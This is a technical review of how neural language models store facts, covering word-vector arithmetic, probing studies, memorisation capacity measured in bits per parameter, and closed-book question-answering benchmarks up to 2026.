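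The table's last row includes designs such as Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2026. Engram uses the last few words of the text to look up vectors in a very large table, so the rest of the network doesn't have to reconstruct common phrases and names. Feldman and colleagues note that learned memories of this kind can improve a model's factual accuracy, but are "not directly inspectable or editable". Training sets the numbers in Engram's table just as it sets the network's other weights. Any facts the table holds are therefore still parametric knowledge, and Engram's successes would support the view that learned parameters are enough.

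## What word vectors hold

Vinyals and Le remarked that their network had no explicit knowledge representation other than its word vectors. Word vectors are also the easiest parameters to examine separately, because researchers can train them without a network that combines words or writes replies. Each word then has one list of numbers, which is the same in every sentence. If someone can recover Oslo's latitude from its list, the information must have come from the words that appear near "Oslo" in text.

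### Skip-gram training

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced skip-gram, a model that takes one word of a text and predicts the words around it. It has no hidden layer, where most networks do much of their computation, so it trains quickly enough to use billions of words. For a text of $T$ words and a window of $m$ words on each side, training maximises

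$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{\substack{-m\le j\le m\\ j\ne 0}}\log p(w_{t+j}\mid w_t)\qquad\text{where}\qquad p(c\mid w)=\frac{e^{\vec w\cdot\vec c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\vec w\cdot\vec c'}}$$

Every word has two vectors. The model uses $\vec w$ when the word is in the middle of the window and $\vec c$ when it is a neighbour. The dot product $\vec w\cdot\vec c$ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way.

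The sum under the fraction runs over the whole vocabulary, which is slow. A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), replaced it with negative sampling. For each real pair, such as "coffee" and its neighbour "cup", the program draws $k$ random neighbours and learns to tell the real one from the random ones. With $\sigma$ as the function that turns any number into a probability, each real pair contributes

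$$\log\sigma(\vec w\cdot\vec c)+k\,\mathbb{E}_{c_N}\!\left[\log\sigma(-\vec w\cdot\vec c_N)\right]$$

"Coffee" and "tea" both occur near "cup", "drink" and "hot". Each time "coffee" occurs near "cup", training moves the vector for "coffee" a little towards the neighbour vector for "cup", and it does the same for "tea". Both vectors must have large dot products with the same neighbour vectors, so they end up close together, even if the two words never share a sentence. Levy and Goldberg (2014) endorsed this intuition in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* but knew of no formal proof.

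They did prove what the dot products come to. If the vectors are long enough, training with negative sampling is at its best when

$$\vec w\cdot\vec c=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}-\log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Suppose a text yields a million pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Paris" is the word in 1,000 of them and "Seine" is the neighbour in 200, so the expected number of pairs with both is 0.2. If the text has 20 such pairs, that is 100 times the chance rate, and the first term is log 100, about 4.6. With five random neighbours per real pair, the target for the dot product is log 100 − log 5, about 3.0.

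Training reaches that number without doing this calculation. "Paris" and "Seine" appear 20 times as a real pair and about once as a random one (five times 0.2). The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is therefore 20/21, which is almost exactly $\sigma(3.0)$.

Word vectors are a compressed table of which words occur near each other. The Wikipedia vocabulary that Levy and Goldberg used had 189,533 words, so the full table has about 36 billion cells. Vectors of 1,000 numbers for every word and every neighbour contain only about 1 per cent as many numbers, so they can only approximate the table, and training gives more weight to frequent pairs. A rare fact that depends on a few cells may be lost in the compression.

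### Paris minus France plus Italy

Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on these vectors can answer some questions. In the invented three-number vectors below, the first number is high for capitals, the second for French things and the third for Italian things. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and a single number seldom has such a clear meaning.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| France | (1, 5, 1) |
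| Paris | (4, 6, 1) |
| Italy | (1, 1, 5) |
| Rome | (4, 1, 6) |
| Milan | (2, 1, 6) |

Paris minus France is (3, 1, 0), the shift from a country to its capital. Adding Italy gives (4, 2, 5). No word has exactly this vector, so the program picks the word whose vector is closest in direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Rome scores 0.98, Milan 0.93 and Italy 0.89, so the answer is Rome.

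Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions of this kind about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, such as "big is to biggest as small is to what?" They counted only the exact expected word as correct. When they trained different models on the same 320 million words, vectors from a recurrent network scored 9 per cent on the questions about meaning and skip-gram vectors scored 55 per cent. Their best skip-gram vectors had 1,000 numbers per word and were trained on six billion words of news. These scored 66.1 per cent on meaning and 65.1 per cent on grammar, while guessing from a million words would score close to zero.

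The mistakes tend to be related words of roughly the right type. Given the pair Japan and sushi, the vectors produced bratwurst for Germany but tapas for France. Given Microsoft and Ballmer, then its chief executive, they produced Jobs for Apple and Yahoo for Google. Averaging the shift over ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, presumably because the quirks of individual pairs partly cancel out.

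Mikolov and colleagues reported that, in ongoing work, they had successfully applied word vectors to "automatic extension of facts in Knowledge Bases" and to checking existing facts, but they gave no figures. Used this way, the vectors supply candidate triples for an explicit store and don't replace it. If the candidates were as accurate as the answers on the analogy test, about one in three would be wrong, so a person or another system would have to check them.

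### Problems with the analogy test

Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three words in the question from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, put them back. The nearest word was then the one that supplies the starting point in 93 per cent of cases, which is "Italy" in the question about Italy's capital. In another 5 per cent, it was the word in the position of "Paris".

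Linzen also tried ignoring the shift and answering with the nearest neighbour of the starting word. This got 70 per cent of the plurals right, because a plural like "bananas" is already close to "banana". Even subtracting the shift instead of adding it got 45 per cent of them right. Over all categories, the standard method scored 60 per cent and the nearest neighbour about 24 per cent, so the shift contributed something, but less than the 60 per cent score alone suggests.

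For well-known capitals, accuracy was 90 per cent when the program had to name the country and 53 per cent when it had to name the capital, as in the famous example with Rome. If a relation corresponds to one consistent shift, reversing the questions should make no difference.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out why the starting word is usually nearest to the sum. Their analysis implies that, if all the vectors have the same length and the two shifts are equally long, the sum is nearer to Rome than to Italy only when the cosine between the shifts is above 0.5. In the invented example, the shifts are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.9. In real vectors trained on Google News, the average cosine was about 0.3 for grammatical endings and 0.2 for encyclopaedic relations such as capitals.

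Even a cosine of 0.2 might not reflect which capital belongs to which country. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the shift from France to Beijing will also resemble the shift from China to Paris. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared correctly matched pairs with shuffled ones. Their score is the chance that two correct shifts are more alike than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means the correct shifts are no more regular than the shuffled ones.

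The vectors scored 0.85 for grammatical endings, 0.68 for word formation, 0.56 for encyclopaedic facts and 0.54 for relations such as synonyms. Some regularity therefore remains after the correction, but it is mostly grammatical. The figure for facts is an average over relations as different as capitals and animal sounds, so the vectors may do well on a few of them. The best result on encyclopaedic facts, 0.67, came from vectors built using ConceptNet, the collection of everyday triples. GloVe, which learns from text alone, reached 0.62.

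The surviving regularity needs an explanation, since nobody trained the vectors to do arithmetic. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, treated each word as a set of attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Each attribute multiplies the chance that a given neighbour appears near the word by its own factor. If being female makes a word four times as likely to occur near "she", then "queen" is four times as likely as "king" to have that neighbour, and "woman" four times as likely as "man". In both cases, the logarithm increases by log 4. Since the dot products approximate these logarithms, the step from king to queen is the same as the step from man to woman.

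This explains the odd earlier finding that the analogies still hold when researchers remove the word pairs themselves, such as "king" with "queen", from the training data. The evidence is spread over "she", "throne" and many other neighbours, so the vectors can support the analogy even if no sentence states it. The theory assumes that the attributes act independently, which can only be roughly true of real words.

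A rival explanation held that "king" and "woman" together should have the same neighbours as "man" and "queen" together. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, found that only 16 per cent of the pairs this explanation needs ever occurred together within a five-word window in their Wikipedia text. Where they could test the explanation, millions of other word pairs typically matched better than the right one.

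### Predicting the contents of a knowledge base

The answer to an analogy is a word, whereas many facts in a knowledge base are numbers or yes-or-no values. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tested how many of these values a program could recover from word vectors. They used skip-gram vectors trained on 100 billion words of news. They took the vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities and collected facts about the same places from Freebase. For countries, this gave 707 numerical attributes, many of them the same quantity in different years, and 247 yes-or-no attributes, such as membership of the World Bank.

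For each attribute, they trained a logistic regression, a simple model that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. They used 60 per cent of the places to train the models, 20 per cent to settle the design and the rest to test. The models therefore had to predict all of a test country's attributes from its word vector, without having been trained on any of its facts.

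Accuracy on the yes-or-no attributes of countries was 90 per cent, against 86 per cent for always giving the more common answer. For numerical attributes, Gupta and colleagues measured how far the prediction was from the true place in a ranking, as a share of the ranking's length. Always predicting the average value gave an average error of 0.35, which the word vectors reduced to 0.22 for countries and 0.25 for cities. They report an overall reduction in error of around 30 per cent. Even a model that received the Freebase facts themselves as input made errors of 0.14 for countries and 0.21 for cities, so the vectors' results are better than they look.

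The results for single attributes of countries are more informative:

| Attribute | Error with word vectors | Error when predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Economic output per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Total economic output | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Numeric ISO country code | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Government debt | 0.33 | 0.19 |
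| Date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The vectors did worse than the average on the last three. For government debt and founding dates, this is partly because Freebase had too few examples to learn from, with 24 and 61 countries respectively. But it had ISO codes for 220 countries, so a lack of data doesn't explain that failure. ISO codes are roughly alphabetical, and people don't write differently about a country because of its code. Calling codes, by contrast, follow geography. Those that begin with 2 are mostly African, for example, so a program that can place a country in Africa can guess the first digit.

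The training text may well contain the sentence "The numeric ISO code for Spain is 724". A knowledge base needs only one entry to store that fact. In skip-gram training, the sentence provides one pairing of "Spain" with "724" among a huge number of pairings of "Spain" with other words. Gupta and colleagues concluded that such vectors cannot easily represent knowledge of the form "property Y of X is Z".

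Total output equals output per person times population, so a program with explicit facts can calculate any one of the three from the other two. The predictions from word vectors didn't follow that relation. They were good for output per person, because writers describe rich and poor countries differently, but much weaker for total output and population.

Some errors came from what people write about places. The program put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, perhaps because texts describe them much as they describe the Seychelles. Still, the distances between cities that it calculated from its predicted coordinates had a correlation of 0.88 with the true distances, which is surprisingly high given that it used only word statistics and a weighted sum.

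### Static vectors and claims about world models

Researchers now use the same method on large language models. They give the model a name such as "Oslo" and train a probe to predict the latitude from the model's internal numbers. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did this with Meta's Llama-2 language models and took their success as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with static vectors, which stay the same in every context. When the name of a place or person had several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors.

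The data covered 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Barenholtz measured success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Static vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 scored about 0.87 and 0.78. So on places, averaged word vectors with no network to process them scored more than half as high as the language model.

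Averaging has an obvious weakness, because it can't separate two people with the same name or work out which place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors that belong to single Wikipedia articles. They are just as static, but training ties each to one identified place or person. The table shows results for places and people that have such a vector, with the typical (median) error beside each $R^2$:

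| Source of the prediction | Places: $R^2$ for latitude / longitude | Places: error | Year of death: $R^2$ | Year of death: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors nearly match Llama-2 on dates, but they have two advantages. Each vector is already tied to the right person, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also where the test data came from. Llama-2 is well ahead on places, with an error of 758 kilometres compared with 2,448 for the article vectors.

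Barenholtz then found that Llama-2's advantage over word vectors came mostly from coarse sorting, of places by country and people by century of death. A predictor that gives every place its country's average position scores 0.96 or higher. One given only the century of a person's death scores almost exactly 1, because the deaths span nearly 2,800 years. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no method ordered the deaths correctly to any useful degree.

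Neighbouring words could produce this kind of sorting. The words most typical of eastern places included the British spellings "learnt", "organising" and "centred", while those most typical of western places included "ucla" and "purdue", the names of American universities. Such words separate regions well, but they can hardly show which of two French villages is further north.

The finding weakens the claim that Llama-2 contains a map much more than the claim that its parameters hold facts. Which country a town is in and which century someone lived in are also facts, of the sort that people enter in knowledge bases. A list of towns by country would fail as a map in much the same way, but it would still contain facts.

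Barenholtz also trained probes on all continents but one, then tested them on the one left out. Every method, including Llama-2, did worse than always guessing the average position. The test is hard because a probe trained without the Americas has never had to produce their longitudes, but a model with a consistent internal scale for longitude should pass it. The largest model Barenholtz tested was the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and larger models might do better.

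Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, make a claim that calls for the same comparison. They took vectors from commercial models that represent whole texts, subtracted those of late texts from those of early ones, and used the resulting direction to sort texts by date, including American presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019. They saw the result as a further sign that such models represent the real world. But political vocabulary changed a good deal over those years, so averaged static vectors might recover much of the order too.

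### Why word counts contain maps and calendars

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why text contains this information. They found that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the gap between them. January appears with February more often than with July, and the pattern is similar for the other months. Much the same is true of years in history and, more roughly, of American states and the distances between them.

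The word vectors for the months form a circle. The dot product of two word vectors reflects how often the words occur together, which for months depends only on the gap between them. Suppose January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), with the other months evenly spaced between them. Neighbouring months then have a dot product of 0.87, months three apart have 0, and months six apart have −1. Real vectors also contain weaker periodic patterns, but the circle is the strongest.

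Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For the states, the strongest patterns in the vectors change gradually across the map, and a weighted sum of them can approximate latitude or longitude. Karkada and colleagues proved that such estimates become more accurate as the probe uses more patterns. They found the same shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

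They also deleted every count of two months occurring together and rebuilt the vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which is also a verb). Words such as "ski" and "beach" are associated with particular seasons, so December and January still have similar vectors because they occur near many of the same words. The calendar is therefore a by-product of thousands of weak associations rather than a set of remembered sentences about which month follows which. This is roughly what Hinton and his colleagues meant when they described knowledge as spread over many units.

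Karkada and Barenholtz agree on most of the evidence but draw different conclusions from it. Barenholtz doubts that a probe has found a model of the world, because word statistics can produce a rough map. Karkada and colleagues treat the same statistics as the source of an internal structure that a language model can use. Both can be right, because knowing where a structure came from doesn't tell us how the model uses it.

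### Choosing the relation and giving the answer

The vector for "France" is the same whether someone asks about the country's capital, its currency or its president. In each of these experiments, something outside the vectors selected the relation. In the analogy test, the example pair of Paris and France selected it, together with a program that searched for the nearest permitted word. Gupta and colleagues needed a separate regression for every attribute and trained each one on explicit facts from Freebase. In the 2015 conversation network, the other weights had to select the relation.

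Adding the word for the relation is a simple alternative, and it sometimes works. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, the word nearest to the sum of "Vietnam" and "capital" was "Hanoi". But the nearest to the sum of "Russian" and "river" was "Moscow", ahead of "Volga River". Addition finds words that go with both of the words added, and it doesn't require the answer to be a river.

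Asking how many legs a cat has raises the same difficulty. "Nine" may well occur near "cat" more often than "four", because cats are said to have nine lives, so a strong association with a number doesn't show what the number counts. Averaging the vectors of a sentence also discards word order. Word vectors by themselves therefore can't support the claim that a network has learned facts it can state, though they can hold a good part of the information it would need.

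Experiments with probes can find a property in word vectors without showing that the network uses it. Latitude, for instance, may be there only because it helps predict local vocabulary. In a more extreme case from Barenholtz, averaged word vectors could separate sentences that describe pain from similar sentences that don't, with a score of 0.85 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Language models scored 0.91 or more, and they were much better at telling pain from intense pleasant excitement. The result for averaged vectors doesn't show that they feel pain or do anything with the distinction.

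Barenholtz left out experiments that alter a model's internal numbers, because static vectors produce no behaviour to compare. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models seem to use these structures, for example using the circle of months to work out which month comes five months after November.

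## How many facts a network's weights can hold and return

Networks store information in their other weights as well as in word vectors. Researchers have measured how much information a whole network can hold, called its capacity, and how many facts it can state when asked. The amount it can state can be far smaller than its capacity.

### Random labels for random inputs

In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) measured how much recurrent networks can store. They generated random strings of zeros and ones, gave each string a random label of 0 or 1, and trained the networks to return the right label. No rule connects the strings to the labels, so a network can do better than chance only by storing labels.

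Each label is worth one bit, the information in a coin toss. If a network labels a fraction $p$ of $b$ strings correctly, the amount it has stored, its mutual information with the true labels, is

$$I = b\,\left[1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

With 1,000 strings, a network that is always right has stored 1,000 bits, and one that is right half the time has stored none. A network that is right 90 per cent of the time has stored about 531 bits, because someone relying on it would need about 469 more to identify the wrong answers.

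With too few strings, some of the network's capacity goes unused, and with too many, it gets most of them right only slightly more often than chance. Collins and colleagues therefore ran more than a thousand trials for each network size to find the number of strings and the training settings that gave the highest total of stored bits. They tested six recurrent designs, including the LSTM. All six stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, about 5 on average. The plain recurrent network stored slightly more than the LSTM but was much harder to train.

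### Invented people and random text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information transformers can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. Each person's details, apart from the name, come to about 48 bits. The birth date accounts for 16 of these, because there were 67,200 possible dates.

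Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers to learn facts from short biographies in varied wording. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, the networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, largely regardless of their size and shape. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit. Mixing in seven parts of useless text for each part of biographies reduced the amount stored after 100 appearances by a further factor of 20. The reduction was only a factor of two when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful text, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page.

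In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits of information, and each string carries 704. If a compression program can use the trained network's predictions to encode a string in 100 bits, the network has stored the other 604. As the researchers added strings, the total information stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits increased capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

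| Experiment | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | One random label for each random string | About 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | About 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented people's details, stated in English | About 2 |

The tasks differ, so these figures don't show that recurrent networks store more than transformers. Collins and colleagues gave their network the whole string and had it output one bit. Morris and colleagues' transformers had to predict entire strings. Allen-Zhu and Li's transformers also had to learn how English sentences express a birth date, and to connect the date with the right name whatever the wording.

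All three figures are also lower bounds, since better training might fit more in. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed, and found that it stored at least about 2 bits per parameter. In some runs with too many random strings, however, the measurement was zero, because when the training budget ran out the adapter had learned the overall statistics of the random tokens but had not begun to store any single string.

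Ordinary text, unlike random material, can be summarised. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual passages until their capacity is full, then increasingly learn patterns that many passages share. Large models are trained on far more text than they can memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of the size of that text.

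### The capacity of the 2015 subtitle network

These figures allow a rough estimate for Vinyals and Le's network. Its second LSTM layer has 4,096 cells, each of which receives 4,096 numbers from the layer below and 4,096 from the layer's own previous state. An LSTM needs four sets of weights for these inputs, three for the gates and one for the new content, so the layer has 4 × 4,096 × 8,192 weights, or about 134 million. If the network used 2,048 numbers for each of its 100,000 output words, the output word vectors add about 205 million more.

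These 339 million weights can hold about 85 megabytes at 2 bits each, or about 210 megabytes at 5 bits each. The estimate leaves out the first layer and the input word vectors, and it assumes that results from laboratory tasks apply to a network trained on film dialogue.

The subtitles contain more information than that, so these weights could not have stored them word for word. A perplexity of 17 corresponds to about 4.1 bits per token, so 923 million tokens come to about 470 megabytes, if the training text was as hard to predict as the test text.

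They had plenty of room for simple facts, though. Even 85 megabytes would hold the details of more than ten million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, and the leg count of every animal ever mentioned in a film would take up almost none of that space. So lack of capacity doesn't explain why the network answered that a spider has three legs. A likelier reason is that characters rarely mention how many legs a spider has, and almost nothing else they say helps the network learn it.

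### Twenty-one million facts in an LSTM

Arcan (2018), in *Translating Questions into Answers using DBPedia n-triples*, tried to put all of DBpedia, a knowledge base of triples extracted from Wikipedia, into a network like the one from 2015. Arcan turned 21 million DBpedia entries into pairs such as "era of Aristotle" and "Ancient philosophy", added 5 million exchanges from film subtitles, and trained an LSTM with two layers of 500 units to produce the second half of each pair from the first.

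The network correctly gave Seoul as the capital of the Korean Empire. But it called the actor Clark Duke a football player and said that Edith Roger, who came from Vestby in Norway, was born in Vienna. Both wrong answers were of the right type, an occupation and a place. The network's answers overall had BLEU scores of 16.5 for phrase overlap and 56 for single-word overlap.

Some of that overlap required no stored facts. The network did well on "official name of" and "genus of", two of the most common relations in the test. In both, the answer tends to repeat part of the question, as with the genus of *Acidomonas methanolica*, which is *Acidomonas*. Arcan also did not report whether the test entries had been in the training data, which makes it hard to tell recall from guessing.

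The network was probably too small to store all of DBpedia, though Arcan saw its correct answers as a sign that a network could. With a typical vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and 500 numbers for each, it would have had about 85 million weights. At 2 to 5 bits per weight, that allows 8 to 20 bits for each entry. Eight bits can distinguish 256 answers, and 20 bits about a million, but the answers averaged 3.6 words and included millions of different names and numbers.

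### ELMo and BERT fill in the blanks

A year later, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested networks trained on ordinary text. Their test, LAMA, turns a triple into a sentence with its last term missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates.

The models included ELMo, built from LSTMs that read the text in both directions, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. The table gives the percentage of blanks for which each model ranked the right word first. The last column shows the score for always giving the test data's most common answer to that kind of question.

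| Source of the facts | ELMo (94M parameters) | BERT (110M) | BERT (340M) | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths | 3.0 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Wikidata, 41 relations | 7.1 | 31.1 | 32.3 | 22.0 |
| ConceptNet, everyday facts | 6.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Reading-comprehension questions | 4.3 | 14.1 | 17.4 | – |

On the Wikidata facts, the larger BERT scored nearly as high as a system that extracted triples from sentences stating the answers. That system scored 33.8, even with help in matching names. But a program that always gave the most common answer could get two thirds of BERT's score. A name can also suggest the answer. BERT gave Rome and Florence about equal probability as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, and a reader who had never heard of him might guess an Italian city too. *K-Adapter* (2020) therefore also used a harder version of LAMA that leaves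 out questions a model can easily answer from the names alone.

LAMA's scoring was too strict in other places. BERT completed "Birds have" with "wings" and got no credit because the answer in ConceptNet was "feathers". The right word was among BERT's ten highest-ranked words for about 60 per cent of the Wikidata facts, so the weights often held some evidence for an answer that BERT didn't rank first.

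### Was recurrence the limit?

ELMo did much worse than a BERT of similar size, even though this version of ELMo had trained on more text. This is weak evidence against recurrent networks, because the method put ELMo at a disadvantage. Petroni and colleagues averaged the predictions of its forward and backward networks, and when the blank comes at the end of the sentence, the backward network's only context is the full stop. They also stressed that they had compared finished models, not different designs trained on the same text.

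The capacity experiments suggest that recurrence doesn't prevent weights from storing information, since LSTMs held about as much per parameter as any network measured so far. The hidden state could also be a bottleneck, but Collins and colleagues found that a network could reproduce a random list of 64 numbers if it had at least 64 units. The 2015 helpdesk network had 1,024 cells, so it had room to store the fact that the user ran Linux, but it apparently hadn't been trained to do so reliably.

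Speed was a more practical limit for older recurrent networks, because reading word by word makes training on very large collections slow. Newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM, RWKV and Mamba can process much of the text in parallel during training, and still carry a fixed-size state when they write an answer. If storage depends mainly on the number of weights and on how often each fact appears, a Mamba model should know about as many facts as a transformer of the same size trained on the same text. The fixed state should matter more when a model has to find one detail in a long document it has just read.

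### Closed-book questions in 2020

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, asked ordinary questions instead of using blanks. They took four sizes of T5, a transformer that had learned to restore missing pieces of web text, and trained each a little further on questions and answers. The models then had to answer new questions without any documents. The scores are percentages of answers that matched the expected wording:

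| T5 model | Natural Questions (web searches) | WebQuestions (web searches) | TriviaQA (quizzes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with extra training on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

For the last row, Roberts and colleagues hid names and dates in sentences from Wikipedia and trained the model to restore them. This raised its TriviaQA score by ten points without adding parameters, so the 11-billion-parameter model had not reached its capacity before. After this training, it was competitive with systems that looked up documents, although the best of those still scored higher on Natural Questions.

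The automatic scoring was too strict. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 Natural Questions answers that it had marked wrong and judged that only 62 per cent were actually wrong. For example, one question asked where the United States launches space shuttles from, and the only accepted answer was "Florida". They estimated the model's true accuracy on answerable questions at 57.8 per cent.

Other researchers thought the results were too generous. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, reported that around 30 per cent of the test questions in these three collections had a close equivalent among the training questions. When they trained another transformer, BART, on WebQuestions, all but five of its 609 correct answers also occurred as answers in the training set. BART scored 1.5 per cent on questions from a reading-comprehension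 test with little overlap.

That last figure probably understates what BART knew, because many reading-comprehension questions make sense only with their passage. For this reason, Petroni and colleagues had kept only 305 questions from the same source. A fact learned from a training question is also stored in the weights, so the overlap isn't evidence against storage, but it does weaken the evidence that the models had learned these facts from ordinary text. All four sizes of T5 had the same training questions, so overlap doesn't easily explain why the larger ones did better.

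Wang and colleagues also tested how much BART could memorise. They trained it on encyclopaedia passages, then hid the key words in the same passages and had it restore them. It restored 87 per cent of the words correctly with 20 passages, 34 per cent with 1,094, and only 4 per cent with 6,020. BART has roughly 400 million parameters, enough to hold 800 million bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate. The 6,020 passages contain perhaps 10 million bits, about 1 per cent of that capacity. Earlier training had already filled some of the rest, but the training method seems to have been the obstacle.

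### Where a transformer keeps its facts

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. In attention layers, each word draws on other words. In feed-forward layers, the network processes each word's vector separately, and many researchers think that most facts are stored there. Ignoring some details, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\text{output}(x)=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the current vector, and training sets the weights in each key $k_i$ and value $v_i$. The function $f$ keeps strong matches and suppresses weak ones. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the vector $x$ matches one key $k_i$ with a strength of 3 and the others hardly at all. The layer then adds three times that key's value $v_i$, which makes "Paris" more likely as the next word. This resembles the lookup in a memory network, except that the keys and values are learned numbers instead of stored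 sentences.

Experiments that change the weights support this account. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ROME, which changes the model's answer about one chosen fact by making a small correction to one feed-forward layer in the middle of the network. A later method, MEMIT, changes tens of thousands of facts. These edits are stronger evidence than a probe could give. But the changes often spread to other facts, especially after many edits, so a fact doesn't have its own slot as a triple does.

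Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers from a network, and it still stored close to 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times. Feed-forward layers are therefore not necessary for storing facts. An ordinary transformer may still keep most of its facts in them, because a network without these layers may learn to store facts elsewhere.

### What models could recall in 2026

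In the largest recent test of closed-book knowledge, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put about 1,300 questions to 201 models released up to mid-2026. Topics include capitals, when bridges and museums opened, and what little-known computer scientists work on. Li used a series of increasingly large models to sort the questions into seven levels of difficulty. For instance, a question belongs to level three if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not.

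GPT-5.5 averaged 82.6 per cent over the seven levels, Claude Fable 5 80.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5 per cent. Models differ much more on rare facts:

| Model | Average over all levels | Level six |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 75.1% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 20.3% |

On level seven, the best models scored only about 22 to 28 per cent, and Li suspects some of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

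Among 93 models with published sizes, those with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher. Supporters of learned parameters had expected larger networks to go on to learn rarer facts, and this result fits. Li's method creates some of the relation by selecting questions that large models answer and smaller ones don't. But scores on SimpleQA, a factual test that other researchers designed, were about as closely related to size in the ten models with published scores. Larger models also usually train on more text, which may explain part of the gain.

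Li compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no significant gain in factual recall over time once size was taken into account. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science test that relies more on reasoning, models of the same size gained about two percentage points a month. Li argues that this is because better training can compress a skill but not an arbitrary fact. If a museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, and reasoning can't reduce that number.

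In some of these models, the feed-forward layers come in many copies called experts, and each word passes through only a few. Li found that a model's total number of parameters predicted its score better than the number used for each word. This fits the idea that facts are spread across all the experts.

### Rare facts and invented answers

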